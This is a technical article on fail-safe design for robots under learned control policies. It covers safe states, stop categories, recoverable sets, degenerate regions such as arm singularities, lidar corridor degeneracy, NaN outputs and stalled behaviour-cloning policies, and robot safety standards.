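# Halting, Backup Control and Recovery as Fail-Safes for Learned Control Policies

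## Safe states, stops and fallbacks: the basic terms

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's observations into motor commands. Engineers train it on recorded data or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Such policies control robot arms, walking robots, drones and cars, and all of them can reach states in which their output is no longer useful. The policy may no longer have a reliable estimate of the machine's position, or the scene may resemble nothing in its training data. A set of such states is a degenerate region. A fail-safe is a design that brings the machine into a safe condition when something goes wrong, even if that means abandoning the task. The most familiar kind stops the machine, but it is hard to judge whether stopping is enough for a machine under learned control.

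Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a full mug across a counter. Its policy sends movements in short batches and computes the next batch while the arm carries out the current one. A person leans in and blocks the camera. The monitor, which decides at run time whether the policy may keep control, finds that the latest usable image is too old and withholds the next batch. Perhaps a quarter of a second of approved motion remains. After that, the arm is still moving, and without new instructions the motors do whatever their electronics do by default. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend an arrangement of this kind, in which each batch of actions has an expiry time and a fallback covers the gap when a batch expires, but the main difficulty is choosing that fallback.

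### What counts as safe

A safe state is a condition that the machine can enter and then remain in at acceptably low risk. A car stopped on a railway crossing is not in a safe state, because staying there is too dangerous. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also cites Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing, for the point that the safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. For example, a policy can shut down correctly while the robot it was balancing falls over.

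A fail-operational design keeps the essential function going after a failure instead of giving up the task. Stolte and colleagues define the difference precisely with a function *o(f)*, where *f* is a given combination of faults. It equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A system is fail-safe when *o(f)* = 0 and fail-unsafe when *o(f)* = −1. When *o(f)* = 1, the system is fail-operational if it still performs at its nominal level or better, and fail-degraded if it falls short, like a car engine in limp-home mode. Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any design that keeps the essential function going, even at reduced performance. This looser sense is more useful for robots.

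Under this definition, the label applies to a combination of faults rather than to a machine, so a single combination that the designers did not cover invalidates the claim that a vehicle "is fail-safe". The label also depends on how much of the system one considers. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. When one motor develops a fault, a mechanism forces it to produce no torque, and that motor has failed safe. This is acceptable because the other motor still steers. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full steering torque alone, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of it.

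Learned policies fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Stolte and colleagues wrote it for faults, and assumed that the designers had specified the system adequately and thought through the limits of the technology. In a degenerate region, a network can produce useless output without any fault, by computing what its training made it compute. The definition of a safe state still applies in that case, but listing faults one by one works less well, since nobody can list in advance every state in which a network will go wrong.

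For automated vehicles, the target state is called the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Despite the name, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires only that this state reduce the risk of a crash, not minimise it. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, but every later version describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk. The entry also shows how much the condition varies. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt on the spot.

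Standards disagree on whether a vehicle in its minimal risk condition is safe. Stolte and colleagues found one draft standard that equates the condition with a safe state and a technical report that distinguishes the two. Under the report's reading, a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose an unacceptable risk. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds a related ambiguity in the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, where the term can mean either the condition a system is able to attain or the one it ought to attain. The drafters of UN rules are also changing their wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* lists an amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre", the manoeuvre that leads to the stop, with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two rows of a table.

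### Five things people call stopping

In everyday speech, stopping a machine can mean either halting or freezing it. Halting it means bringing it to rest under control and keeping it there, while freezing it means only that the command stops updating, which may leave the machine moving. Together, the two terms cover at least five things an engineer can do to the motors.

| | Robot arm | Car | Biped | Aircraft |
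|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Sags unless brakes clamp the joints; may drop its load | Coasts, perhaps without power steering | Collapses | An aeroplane glides if its controls still work; a quadcopter falls |
| Brake, then cut the power | Comes to rest and stays there | Stops, possibly in a live lane | Tips over like a pole unless it first reaches a stable stance | Has no equivalent before landing |
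| Hold position under power | Keeps hold of its load, and keeps pressing on whatever it touches | Stands still, even on a slope, once it has stopped | Stands if it was standing; topples if it was in mid-stride | A quadcopter hovers if it knows where it is; an aeroplane cannot |
| Send a zero command | Stops if the command sets speed; sags if it sets torque | Rolls on with its wheels straight | Buckles at zero torque; stiffens in mid-step at zero joint speed | A trimmed aeroplane roughly holds its course; a quadcopter at zero thrust drops |
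| Repeat the last command | Stays at a position target, but keeps moving on a speed command | Keeps its throttle and its steering angle, bend or no bend | Falls within a step or so | Continues the climb or turn it was in |

Machinery standards have formal categories for cutting power, for braking before cutting power, and for stopping with the power on. Zero commands and repeated commands come from computing, where the usual worry is a control program that fails to deliver its output on time. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) gives holding the previous value and sending zero as the standard examples of what an actuator can do when this happens. Neither option is neutral. The effect of a zero command depends on what the command sets, and Stolte and colleagues remark that when a component must be active all the time, its sudden silence also carries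 information.

Stopping a robot arm safely looks close to a solved problem. *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor's trade article in Machine Design, makes the usual contrast between a stationary arm, which cutting the power typically makes safe, and a humanoid, which falls. Even with an arm, though, removing power may release a load, as Gao and colleagues point out. Industrial robots are normally protected by suddenly braking the joints, but according to the project page for *AI-SafeHumanRobot* at RPTU, a German university, this turns a humanoid into a standing pendulum that falls over uncontrollably.

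Some manufacturers' stops do not fit neatly into any row of the table. According to Rainbow Robotics, the emergency stop on its legged robot RBQ puts every joint into high damping, so the legs resist movement but accept no commands. In its manual, the company tells operators to allow up to about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground, and more on slopes. *Emergency Stop Button*, from ROBOTIS, describes a wheeled robot whose button stops the drive motors but leaves their torque on so that the robot does not slide downhill. ISO's safety requirements for industrial robots that balance by active control are still only a committee draft.

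### Three sets, one inside another

Any fallback works from some states and fails from others, where a state includes the machine's speed as well as its position. Engineers describe these limits with three sets of states.

The safe set, *S*, contains every state in which no harm is occurring. A backup controller is a separate controller, usually simpler and better verified, that takes over from the learned policy. The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which a given backup controller can keep the machine inside *S*. The trigger set, *T*, contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned policy in control. When the machine leaves *T*, the monitor hands control to the backup. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, writes the relation as *T* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *S*. The paper studies a mobile phone network, but the same reasoning applies to anything that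 moves.

A car heading for a wall is in the safe set, *S*, while any gap remains. It is in the recoverable set, *R*, only if the gap is at least as long as its braking distance at its present speed. *R* lies inside *S* because no controller can prevent a harm that is already happening, and it is usually much smaller because machines have momentum. Gao and colleagues describe the same situation for a robot that is within its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. The two sets are equal only when the backup can hold the machine at the edge of *S*.

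The trigger set has to be smaller still because sensor readings arrive late, the monitor takes time to compute, and the brakes take time to engage, all while the untrusted policy is still driving. The monitor must therefore act while the gap still covers the braking distance plus the farthest the car could travel during the delay under the policy's worst behavior. Errors in the state estimate use up more of this margin. So does limiting false alarms, which are interventions when the policy would have succeeded. Al-Eryani notes that tuning a monitor to a chosen false-alarm rate enlarges the trigger set and so reduces the margin.

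A monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set will thus apply the brakes when the bumper is about to touch the wall. Once the backup can no longer rescue the machine, it is too late for the monitor to act, even if no harm has happened yet. Al-Eryani calls confusing *R* with *S* a common error in applied work. Al-Eryani also requires the backup to have more control authority than the policy, since a weaker backup could not undo what the policy had done. On a robot the two normally share one set of motors, so the designer would have to create that margin by limiting what the policy may command.

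Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) give an example of a certified recoverable set in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*. The set is a tube of states around a path that a trusted controller can follow, and the whole tube lies inside the safe set. They prove that switching to this controller from anywhere in the tube brings the machine back towards the path exponentially fast. Their scheduler makes the switch before the last moment at which the proof applies. Until then, the learned policy runs unmodified and needs no certificate of its own. They call the trusted controller a "recovery mode", although it is a backup controller in the ordinary sense.

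Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on which controller takes over. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) replaces a single universal safe set with one for each controller, and requires the designer to verify beforehand that the machine will be within the fallback's own region when the switch happens. In *RESCUE* (2026), a method for judging whether a robot monitor's alarms are worth acting on, recoverability also depends on the remaining time and how the robot executes its actions. A shorter deadline changes the recoverable set even if the robot and its policy stay the same. If the fallback is a stop, the relevant set is the stoppable set, which contains the states from which a given stopping controller can reach a safe stop with at least a chosen probability. A running biped may be outside this set even when it can easily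 take three more steps.

Recovery can also become gradually less effective the later it starts. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to movements. The experimenters disturbed a simulated robot mid-task, then guided it back towards a situation that the policy knew. The robot completed 73.3% of its tasks when the guidance came on time, 65.8% when it came ten control steps late, and 58.3% when it came forty steps late, with a slight rise at thirty. These figures measure completed tasks, and a robot can fail at its task without harming anyone.

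### Getting safe and getting back to work

Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that are often all called "recovery". Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard but does not guarantee task recovery, which restores the conditions under which the robot can still achieve its goal. Task recovery, in turn, does not guarantee task resumption, in which the robot continues the task.

The robot with the mug achieves safe-state recovery if it comes to rest clear of the person, or if it has a clear path to a suitable surface and sets the mug down there. It also achieves task recovery if the mug is then upright and within reach, the person has moved away and the camera can see again. Safe-state recovery does not guarantee task recovery. If the mug has tipped over and spilled its coffee, nobody is in danger, but waiting will not make the task possible again. Restarting the software does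 not establish either kind of recovery, because the counter may have changed since the plan was saved, and the robot needs fresh observations to check.

A state is in the recoverable set if the backup can prevent harm from there, even if the task can never be completed. A recovery behaviour, by contrast, is an action meant to return the machine to states from which the original policy can continue.

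### Where the positions part

When a learned policy enters a degenerate region, engineers have broadly three options. They can halt the machine and leave the next step to a person. They can hand over to a backup controller, which may stop the machine but can also keep a biped on its feet or fly a drone home. Or they can attempt a recovery behaviour and then let the learned policy continue. Many designs combine these options, so the disagreement is mostly about which to try first and which to use if that fails.

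The choice between halting, backup control and recovery depends on three questions. The first is whether the machine can reach a safe stop from its current state. An arm usually can, but a biped in mid-stride may not, so there is a strong case for a backup that keeps it walking. The second is whether the machine is safe once it has stopped. A caged arm usually is, while the safety of a car stopped in a live lane depends on what other drivers do. The third is whether the monitor can detect trouble in time. If it leaves the policy in control and the policy fails, none of the three options helps. False alarms affect each option differently. A halting robot may lose its task every time, whereas a robot that recovers might lose a few seconds. However, recovery also requires the system to judge when the policy is fit to resume control, a decision that a plain halt leaves to a person.

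## How learned controllers enter degenerate regions

Whether a halt, a backup controller or a recovery behaviour will work depends partly on how the policy entered the degenerate region. The machine's geometry can make a command impossible to carry out. The sensors can stop supplying a usable position, or the arithmetic can produce a value that no motor can follow. The policy can also reach a situation its training did not prepare it for, or stall. Each failure leaves a different trace for a monitor to detect.

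### Singular postures

Some manipulation policies output a movement of the robot's hand and leave other software to calculate the joint speeds that produce it. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, fails at a singularity, a posture in which no combination of joint speeds can move the hand in a particular direction. A fully straightened arm is a familiar example, since no joint can push the hand any farther out.

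In an arm with two links, each 1 m long, the distance from shoulder to hand is 2cos(*q*/2), where *q* is the bend at the elbow and *q* = 0 means a straight arm. Differentiating this shows that the hand's radial speed, towards or away from the shoulder, is sin(*q*/2) times the elbow's angular speed. If a policy commands a radial speed of 0.1 m/s when the elbow is bent at 90 degrees, the elbow has to turn at 0.1/0.707, or about 0.14 rad/s. At 1 degree, sin(*q*/2) is only 0.0087, and the same hand speed requires 11.5 rad/s, nearly two turns a second. At 0 degrees the calculation divides by zero. A monitor that checked only the policy's output would miss the problem, because the commanded hand speed stays at a modest 0.1 m/s throughout.

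On a real arm, joint speeds like these exceed a limit. Trossen Robotics' *Error Codes*, a reference for the company's arms, lists singular postures as a cause of excessive joint speed and effort. The controller sets the arm to idle when a joint exceeds a limit.

For an arm with more joints, a matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, replaces sin(*q*/2) and converts joint speeds into hand velocity. Two quantities measure how close *J* is to a singularity. The condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, which compares the hand's easiest direction of movement with its hardest. It grows without limit as the arm approaches a singularity, while manipulability, √det(*JJ*ᵀ), falls to zero. For the two-link arm, manipulability equals sin *q*, which is 1 at 90 degrees and 0.017 at 1 degree. Both quantities depend only on the joint angles, so software can compute them before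 the arm moves.

The standard cure is damped least squares. It replaces the exact inverse with

*q̇* = *J*ᵀ(*JJ*ᵀ + *λ*²*I*)⁻¹*v*,

where *q̇* is the vector of joint speeds, *v* is the commanded hand velocity, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a damping constant that keeps the result bounded. For the elbow and the radial direction alone, *J* is just the number sin(*q*/2), and the formula reduces to *Jv*/(*J*² + *λ*²). With *λ* = 0.1, damping costs the hand about 2% of its speed at 90 degrees. The elbow never turns faster than 0.5 rad/s, a peak that it reaches at a bend of about 11 degrees, where the hand moves at half the commanded speed. At 1 degree, the elbow turns at about 0.09 rad/s instead of 11.5, and the hand creeps along at less than 1 mm/s instead of 100. In a perfectly straight arm the elbow command is exactly zero.

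Damping, the standard fix for runaway joint speeds, therefore comes close to freezing the arm. Engineers can reduce this effect by raising the damping factor *λ* only as manipulability falls, or by damping only the directions that need it, but neither change lets the hand move in the direction it has lost. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics* (Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee, 2026) lists no escape mechanism for the classical iterative methods in its taxonomy. It does describe an analytical method that deliberately moves the arm out of the singular set, but engineers must derive it separately for each type of arm. Trossen Robotics recommends commanding the joints directly instead of the hand, which is a simpler way through the singularity. Stopping the arm is not difficult, because zero joint speed is a valid command in every posture.

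The singularity is a property of the mechanism, so it remains even when a neural network outputs joint angles directly and performs no division. Networks also introduce another problem because most hand positions allow more than one posture. The two-link arm, for example, can reach a point with its elbow bent to the left or to the right. If the training data contain both postures equally often, a network trained to minimise squared error learns their average, which is a straight arm that points at the target but overshoots it and is singular.

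Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee compared 12 inverse kinematics solvers on a model of the Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints, and counted a success when the hand's position came within 1 mm of the target. All five classical solvers succeeded on all 500 targets. A plain network succeeded on none, with a mean error of about 10 mm. IKFlow, a learned solver that generates many candidate postures, succeeded on 58.6%. Refining the learned answers with damped least squares raised the success rate to 100% for the plain network and IKFlow, and from 0% to 98.6% for another network, CycleIK. The refinement worked from starting errors as large as 207 mm but failed from some much smaller ones.

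The learned solvers did worse near singularities. IKFlow's success rate was 63% on targets like those in its training data and 33% on targets designed to be near-singular. GGIK, which builds on a graph of the arm's structure, scored 0% on both sets without refinement. With refinement, it scored 100% on the first set and 93% on the near-singular set.

These results are weaker evidence about singularities than they seem. The experimenters made the near-singular targets by setting one of the Panda's wrist joints close to zero, which barely affects a test that scores only the position of the hand. The highest condition number in the main test was about 58. The two-link arm reaches that value at a bend of 5 degrees, and about 290 at 1 degree. IKFlow's decline may therefore be due as much to unfamiliar postures as to geometry. The plain network missed its targets even in the easiest postures, so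 it was inaccurate everywhere. The paper also reports how varied IKFlow's answers were at condition numbers above 100, but its main test had no targets in that range. The benchmark does support keeping a classical solver as a backup for a learned one.

### Lost directions in the position estimate

A robot's estimate of its own position can lose a direction in much the same way. Many mobile robots work out how far they have moved by matching successive scans from a lidar. The software looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that make the new scan fit the old one, by minimising

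*C*(*R*, *t*) = Σ [*n*ᵢ · (*Rp*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ)]².

Here *p*ᵢ is a point in the new scan, *q*ᵢ is the matching point in the old one, and *n*ᵢ is the direction the surface faces there. In a bare, straight corridor, every *n*ᵢ points across the passage or up and down. Adding any lengthwise shift to *t* leaves every term of the sum unchanged, so the scans fit equally well whether the robot has moved a metre or not at all.

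The more sharply *C* curves in a direction, the more precisely the laser scan fixes the robot's position in that direction. If 990 of 1,000 laser points lie on the side walls and ten lie on a door frame that faces along the corridor, then for lengthwise and sideways shifts alone, the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, has eigenvalues in the ratio 10 to 990. The error in each direction is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so the robot's lengthwise position is about ten times as uncertain as its sideways position. Without the door frame, the smaller eigenvalue is zero and the lengthwise error has no bound. *SA-LIVO* (2026), a method that combines laser, camera and motion sensors, describes the Hessian in corridors, tunnels and open floors as nearly singular. The algebra is the same as for the straightened arm, except that here it magnifies measurement noise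 instead of joint speed.

A widely used test (Zhang, Kaess and Singh, 2016) treats a direction as degenerate when its eigenvalue falls below a threshold, and then leaves the estimate unchanged in that direction. In *LiLi*, Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl (2026) tried it on a wheeled robot in a curved tunnel 260 m long. A standard positioning system without the test failed as soon as the robot entered. With the test, and with wheel rotation used to estimate motion in the degenerate direction, the robot completed a single pass with an error of 0.37 m. On a 430 m round trip, however, the test missed the degeneracy at the cluttered tunnel entrance. The resulting error corrupted the map, which then prevented the test from detecting the degeneracy later.

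Hulchuk and colleagues trace this weakness to an assumption that each laser point stays matched to the same point in the old scan. Their alternative shifts the estimated position, repeats the matching and checks whether the estimate returns to its original position. If it settles elsewhere, the scan does not constrain the position in the direction of the shift. This version completed the round trip with an error of 0.54 m, although it may raise false alarms in highly repetitive surroundings.

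Leaving the estimate unchanged is the estimator's version of a freeze. In *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that this keeps the estimator stable but adds no information about the lost direction, so the robot's position error keeps growing as it drives. In a round pipe, the robot may also lose track of its rotation about the pipe's axis. Their method records pipe joints and structural rings on the way out and recognises them on the way back to determine the robot's position along the pipe. *DGV-DLIVO* (2026) instead uses a camera, but only for the direction that the laser has lost, because the laser's estimates in the other directions are still reliable.

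This estimate looks like any other position, so a policy that receives it as an input has no indication that one coordinate is useless unless engineers also supply the eigenvalues. A wheeled robot can still brake without knowing how far along the tunnel it is, but standing still will not restore the lost coordinate, because every new scan looks like the last one. The robot has to move to find a landmark. A drone is worse off because it needs a position estimate just to hover in place.

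### Outputs that are not usable numbers

Numerical failures range from commands that are too large to values that are meaningless. The mildest is saturation, in which the policy's output exceeds what the motor can deliver and software reduces it to the limit. The command is still valid, but it no longer varies with the situation, since outputs of twice the limit and five times the limit produce the same motion. PickNik's *Joint Velocity Controller*, robot software that accepts joint speeds from learned policies and other sources, scales all the joint speeds down together to preserve the direction of motion. This prevents excessive speed but does not correct the direction if the policy chose a wrong one.

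Overflow occurs when a number is too large for the format that has to store it. In the best-known case, which involved conventional software rather than a learned policy, a rocket was lost because a component shut itself down on detecting this error. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that on 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 m, then broke up and exploded. Software in its guidance units had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The active unit detected the error, declared a failure and stopped sending attitude data, which seems sensible in isolation, but it sent a diagnostic pattern in place of the data. The main computer interpreted the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection. The computer could not switch to the backup unit,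 which had already failed with the same error.

Computers represent undefined results, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN (not a number). Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad sensor reading can turn a network's entire output into NaN. Simple safety checks can miss it because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. For example, a rule that stops a motor when its speed exceeds a limit will not trigger if the measured speed is NaN.

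The motor's next action depends on a convention that its maker chose. In mjbots' *Register Reference*, the manual for a motor controller called moteus, a NaN position means "use the current position value" and a NaN velocity means zero, so sending both holds the joint still. If the position is NaN but the velocity is valid, the joint keeps turning. A NaN in the timeout field removes the timeout that protects against a policy that stops sending commands. Leaving the position out can be more dangerous than sending NaN, because the controller treats a missing position as 0.0 and, unless someone has set a speed or acceleration limit, the motor will try to reach that position at once.

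These conventions also change between versions. *Archives*, a blog about the same controller, reports that a NaN velocity once had no defined meaning and left the device mostly non-functional.

Other makers reject the value, with different results. Trossen Robotics' controller discards an input containing NaN or infinity and keeps the previous inputs, which is a freeze, although the company's general rule is to set every joint to idle after a runtime error. PickNik's software brakes the joints within their acceleration limits, which is much closer to a halt. It never releases the joints or abruptly cuts the command to zero. It also brakes them this way if no command arrives for 0.2 seconds. It does not check whether the arm follows its commands, and PickNik leaves reaching a safe state to the robot's driver software and physical safety equipment. A software library for Franka arms, which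 ROS's *Class Robot* documents, raises an error and leaves the calling program to handle it.

Checking whether a number is finite takes little computation and gives an exact answer, so there is little reason to let a NaN reach a motor. The check does not catch wrong commands that are finite.

### Policies that drift or stall

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded pairs of observations and actions. Once the policy is in control, its actions determine what it observes next. A small error can take the machine slightly outside the recorded data, where the next error is likely to be larger. The policy's output remains finite and may look smooth even as the errors grow.

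A learned controller can also get stuck doing nothing. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) identified this failure, which they named the inertia problem, in a simulated car trained on an expert driver's camera images, speed and actions. Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the system records ten frames a second. The car is stationary in all 300 frames, and the correct action is to stay put in about 299 of them and to pull away in the last. A network that ignores the light and learns to stay put whenever the car is stationary is right in more than 99% of these frames. But when that network drives, a stopped car stays at zero speed, which at the next step again leads the network not to accelerate.

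More driving data does not necessarily help, since most of it contains the same few behaviours. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance could even fall as the dataset grew. As a remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to look for visual cues such as free road or a green light. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) report in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this remedy led to many collisions, probably because it overcorrected. They also found that inertia is hard to distinguish from a perception error, since a car that mistakes part of the scenery for a pedestrian will also wait forever. Making the policy less inclined to wait would not fix that error. Their own design predicts whether there is a reason to stop before it chooses the controls, and they report that it almost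 eliminated inertia.

The copycat problem is closely related. A policy that receives recent observations can infer its previous action from them and learn to repeat it, because consecutive actions in smooth demonstrations are usually similar. Both problems are forms of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, conclude that this family of errors remains a hazard. Each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy, asking an expert for the right action while the policy runs, is expensive. They add a new case from robots that learn while an operator corrects them. A large base policy proposes an action *a*_b, the operator overrides it with *a*_h, and a small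 second network learns the correction *a*_h − *a*_b. If the small network receives *a*_b as an input, it can reproduce the −*a*_b term by copying that input with its sign reversed, which leaves it to learn *a*_h, the operator's entire action. When the system adds the network's output to *a*_b, the base policy's contribution cancels out.

They prove that, with this input, learning the correction is mathematically the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, whatever the training data. More data therefore cannot remove the shortcut. They do not prove that cloning must fail, but they argue that a small network with a handful of corrections cannot learn a task that a much larger one has already failed to learn. Withholding *a*_b from the small network avoids the problem. In a plug-insertion test, their system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

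A stall can also begin in the hardware. *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by refining noise step by step. On a real arm, successive sequences sometimes became almost identical, and the commanded movements were too small to overcome static friction in the joints and dead zones in the motor control. Because the arm stayed still, the policy's input barely changed, and its next actions were likely to be similar.

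The stagnation test measures the size of the difference between consecutive action sequences. The system adds a little random noise to the starting point of the next sequence only if that difference is below 0.01, and the policy then refines the result as usual. This shortened episodes on the real arm by 59% on average. The experiments covered two block-moving tasks on one small arm, and the real arm needed more noise than the simulated ones, so the settings may not carry over to other machines.

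### What a monitor can know beforehand

Singular postures are the easiest of these regions to map. Engineers can compute them from the arm's dimensions before it moves, and a planner can then require manipulability to stay above a chosen minimum. Nobody can list every input that will produce a NaN, but software can recognise one with certainty before it reaches the motor. For position estimates, an engineer can mark a known tunnel on a map, but detecting at run time that a direction is lost still depends on a threshold, which failed in the tunnel experiment.

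No formula defines the edge of the training data, so a monitor has to estimate it from examples, as learned failure detectors do. It will therefore sometimes flag states the data covers or miss states outside it.

A stall is different because the halt is itself the fault. Ordinary safety checks detect excessive speed or force, or a joint beyond its limit, and a stalled robot passes all of them. Ordering it to stop changes nothing. Letting it continue may not help either, because the policy keeps receiving the same observations and will probably output similar actions. Recognising a stall requires information about whether the robot should be moving. A test based only on changes in the commands, such as STEP's, cannot distinguish an arm that hangs motionless above a block because of friction and needs a push from one that must stay still until a person withdraws a hand.

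## The case for halting

A halt works the same way whatever has gone wrong with the policy. A singular posture, a NaN and an unfamiliar scene each need a different fix, but an engineer can bring the arm to rest without first working out which has occurred. (A stalled policy is the exception, since the arm has already stopped.) This is a large part of why some engineers favour halting, because a fallback that depends on a diagnosis fails when the diagnosis is wrong.

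Supporters of halting also argue that a stop requires very little trust, because it can act directly on the motors' power supply and nobody has to understand the network to know that it will work. Engineers can test the stop on its own, with a robot arm moving at full speed and carrying its heaviest load, and measure how far the arm travels before it comes to rest. Once the arm is at rest, it has no kinetic energy left to hurt anyone, and a person can look at the scene and decide what to do next.

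The EU's AI Act contains a version of this last argument. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". In this wording, the halt and the safe state are separate. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), AI in machinery left the direct scope of the high-risk rules, including this one, on 27 July 2026, and the Commission can now set AI-specific safety requirements under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the official reason for the change, which is to simplify the rules for machinery that contains AI.

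### Stopping when the signal is lost

Factory engineers used the principle of "de-energise to trip" long before neural networks controlled robot arms. Under this principle, a machine runs only while it receives a continuous signal. In a simple circuit, a current runs through the emergency button, the gate switch and the monitor's output, and holds closed a relay that feeds the motors. Pressing the button, opening the gate or cutting a wire interrupts the current, which opens the relay and cuts power to the motors.

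According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024), the American standard NFPA 79 requires non-retentive relays, which open when they lose current, for an immediate power cut. The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires a machine's moving parts to stop or be unable to start if a component of a protective device, such as a light curtain, fails or is missing.

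The principle also means that a learned policy's monitor should keep renewing its permission for the arm to move, rather than send an alarm only when it detects trouble. A crashed monitor can't send an alarm, so the arm would carry on, but if the arm needs renewed permission, the same crash stops it. Neither arrangement helps when the monitor is running normally but misjudges the situation.

### Three ways to stop a loaded arm

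IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for a robot arm. Category 0 removes the power at once. Category 1 brings the arm to rest under control and then removes the power. Category 2 also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

Suppose an arm is carrying a 10 kg casting at 2 m/s, 1.5 m above the floor. The casting has 20 J of kinetic energy and would release about 147 J more if it fell. A successful stop removes the 20 J, but the 147 J remain for as long as the casting is in the air, so the safety of stopping depends largely on what is holding the casting up.

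In a category 0 stop, the motors stop producing torque. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* says the joints would keep turning through inertia, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment. If they took a tenth of a second to grip, a freely falling mass would drop about 5 cm. Each joint also brakes as hard as it can, independently of the others, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can therefore leave its programmed path. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety electronics develop a fault. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* says this kind of stop can wear out the joint brakes and tells users to avoid it where they can.

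A category 1 stop is gentler because the motors slow the arm along its path, and the brakes only have to hold a casting that is already still. But it relies on working motor control, so some makers cut the power after a fixed time. The delay is 300 milliseconds in RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* and about one second in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of ABB's manual for its IRC5 controller. If the motors failed to slow it, an arm moving at 2 m/s would travel 0.6 m before the shorter timer expired and about 2 m before the longer one did.

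The definitions do not address a difficulty with learned policies. An arm can stop along its programmed path only if it has one, and a policy that issues one short movement at a time provides no path beyond that movement. The simplest solution is to slow every joint as quickly as possible, as Rainbow Robotics does in categories 1 and 2, and to leave enough clearance for the arm to drift off course.

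In category 2, the motors keep holding the casting, and the arm can resume work without a restart. This is the most convenient stop, but it depends on electronics that could fail. ABB's manual for its IRB 2600 arm defines an emergency stop as one that removes the drive power, which rules out category 2 for emergencies. The default on that arm is category 0, although ABB prefers category 1.

### What the 2025 robot standard changed

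ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell it works in. Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions and that the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

The contents list in CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of Part 1, includes functions for emergency, protective and normal stops, for limiting stopping time and stopping distance, and for monitoring a standstill. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that an emergency stop ends every hazardous function, while a protective stop ends those that a device such as a gate switch is meant to control. By default, the emergency stop may be one reliability level lower than the protective stop.

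The normal stop is new. It is meant for routine use, such as stopping the robot at the end of a shift, and should not unintentionally release the load. IBF Solutions adds that it should also discourage people from using the emergency button for everyday stops. The normal stop suits learned policies rather well because most of the policy problems a monitor flags are not emergencies. A blurred camera image, for example, is little reason to stop the robot abruptly.

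KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an account of the final draft, also describes new requirements for cases where a power failure and gravity together could move a stopped arm. Where safety depends on the arm holding its position, a safety function must check that it does. It must also be possible to lock the arm in place with the power off. The methods for measuring stopping time and distance are binding, so the cell's designer has a tested figure to compare with the space available.

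On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The standard does not settle how far a learned component may perform a safety function. KAN notes that the final drafts did not support the new EU requirements on self-developing AI that performs safety functions. The standard is therefore more useful for building a conventional stop around a learned policy than for approving a learned monitor that decides when to stop.

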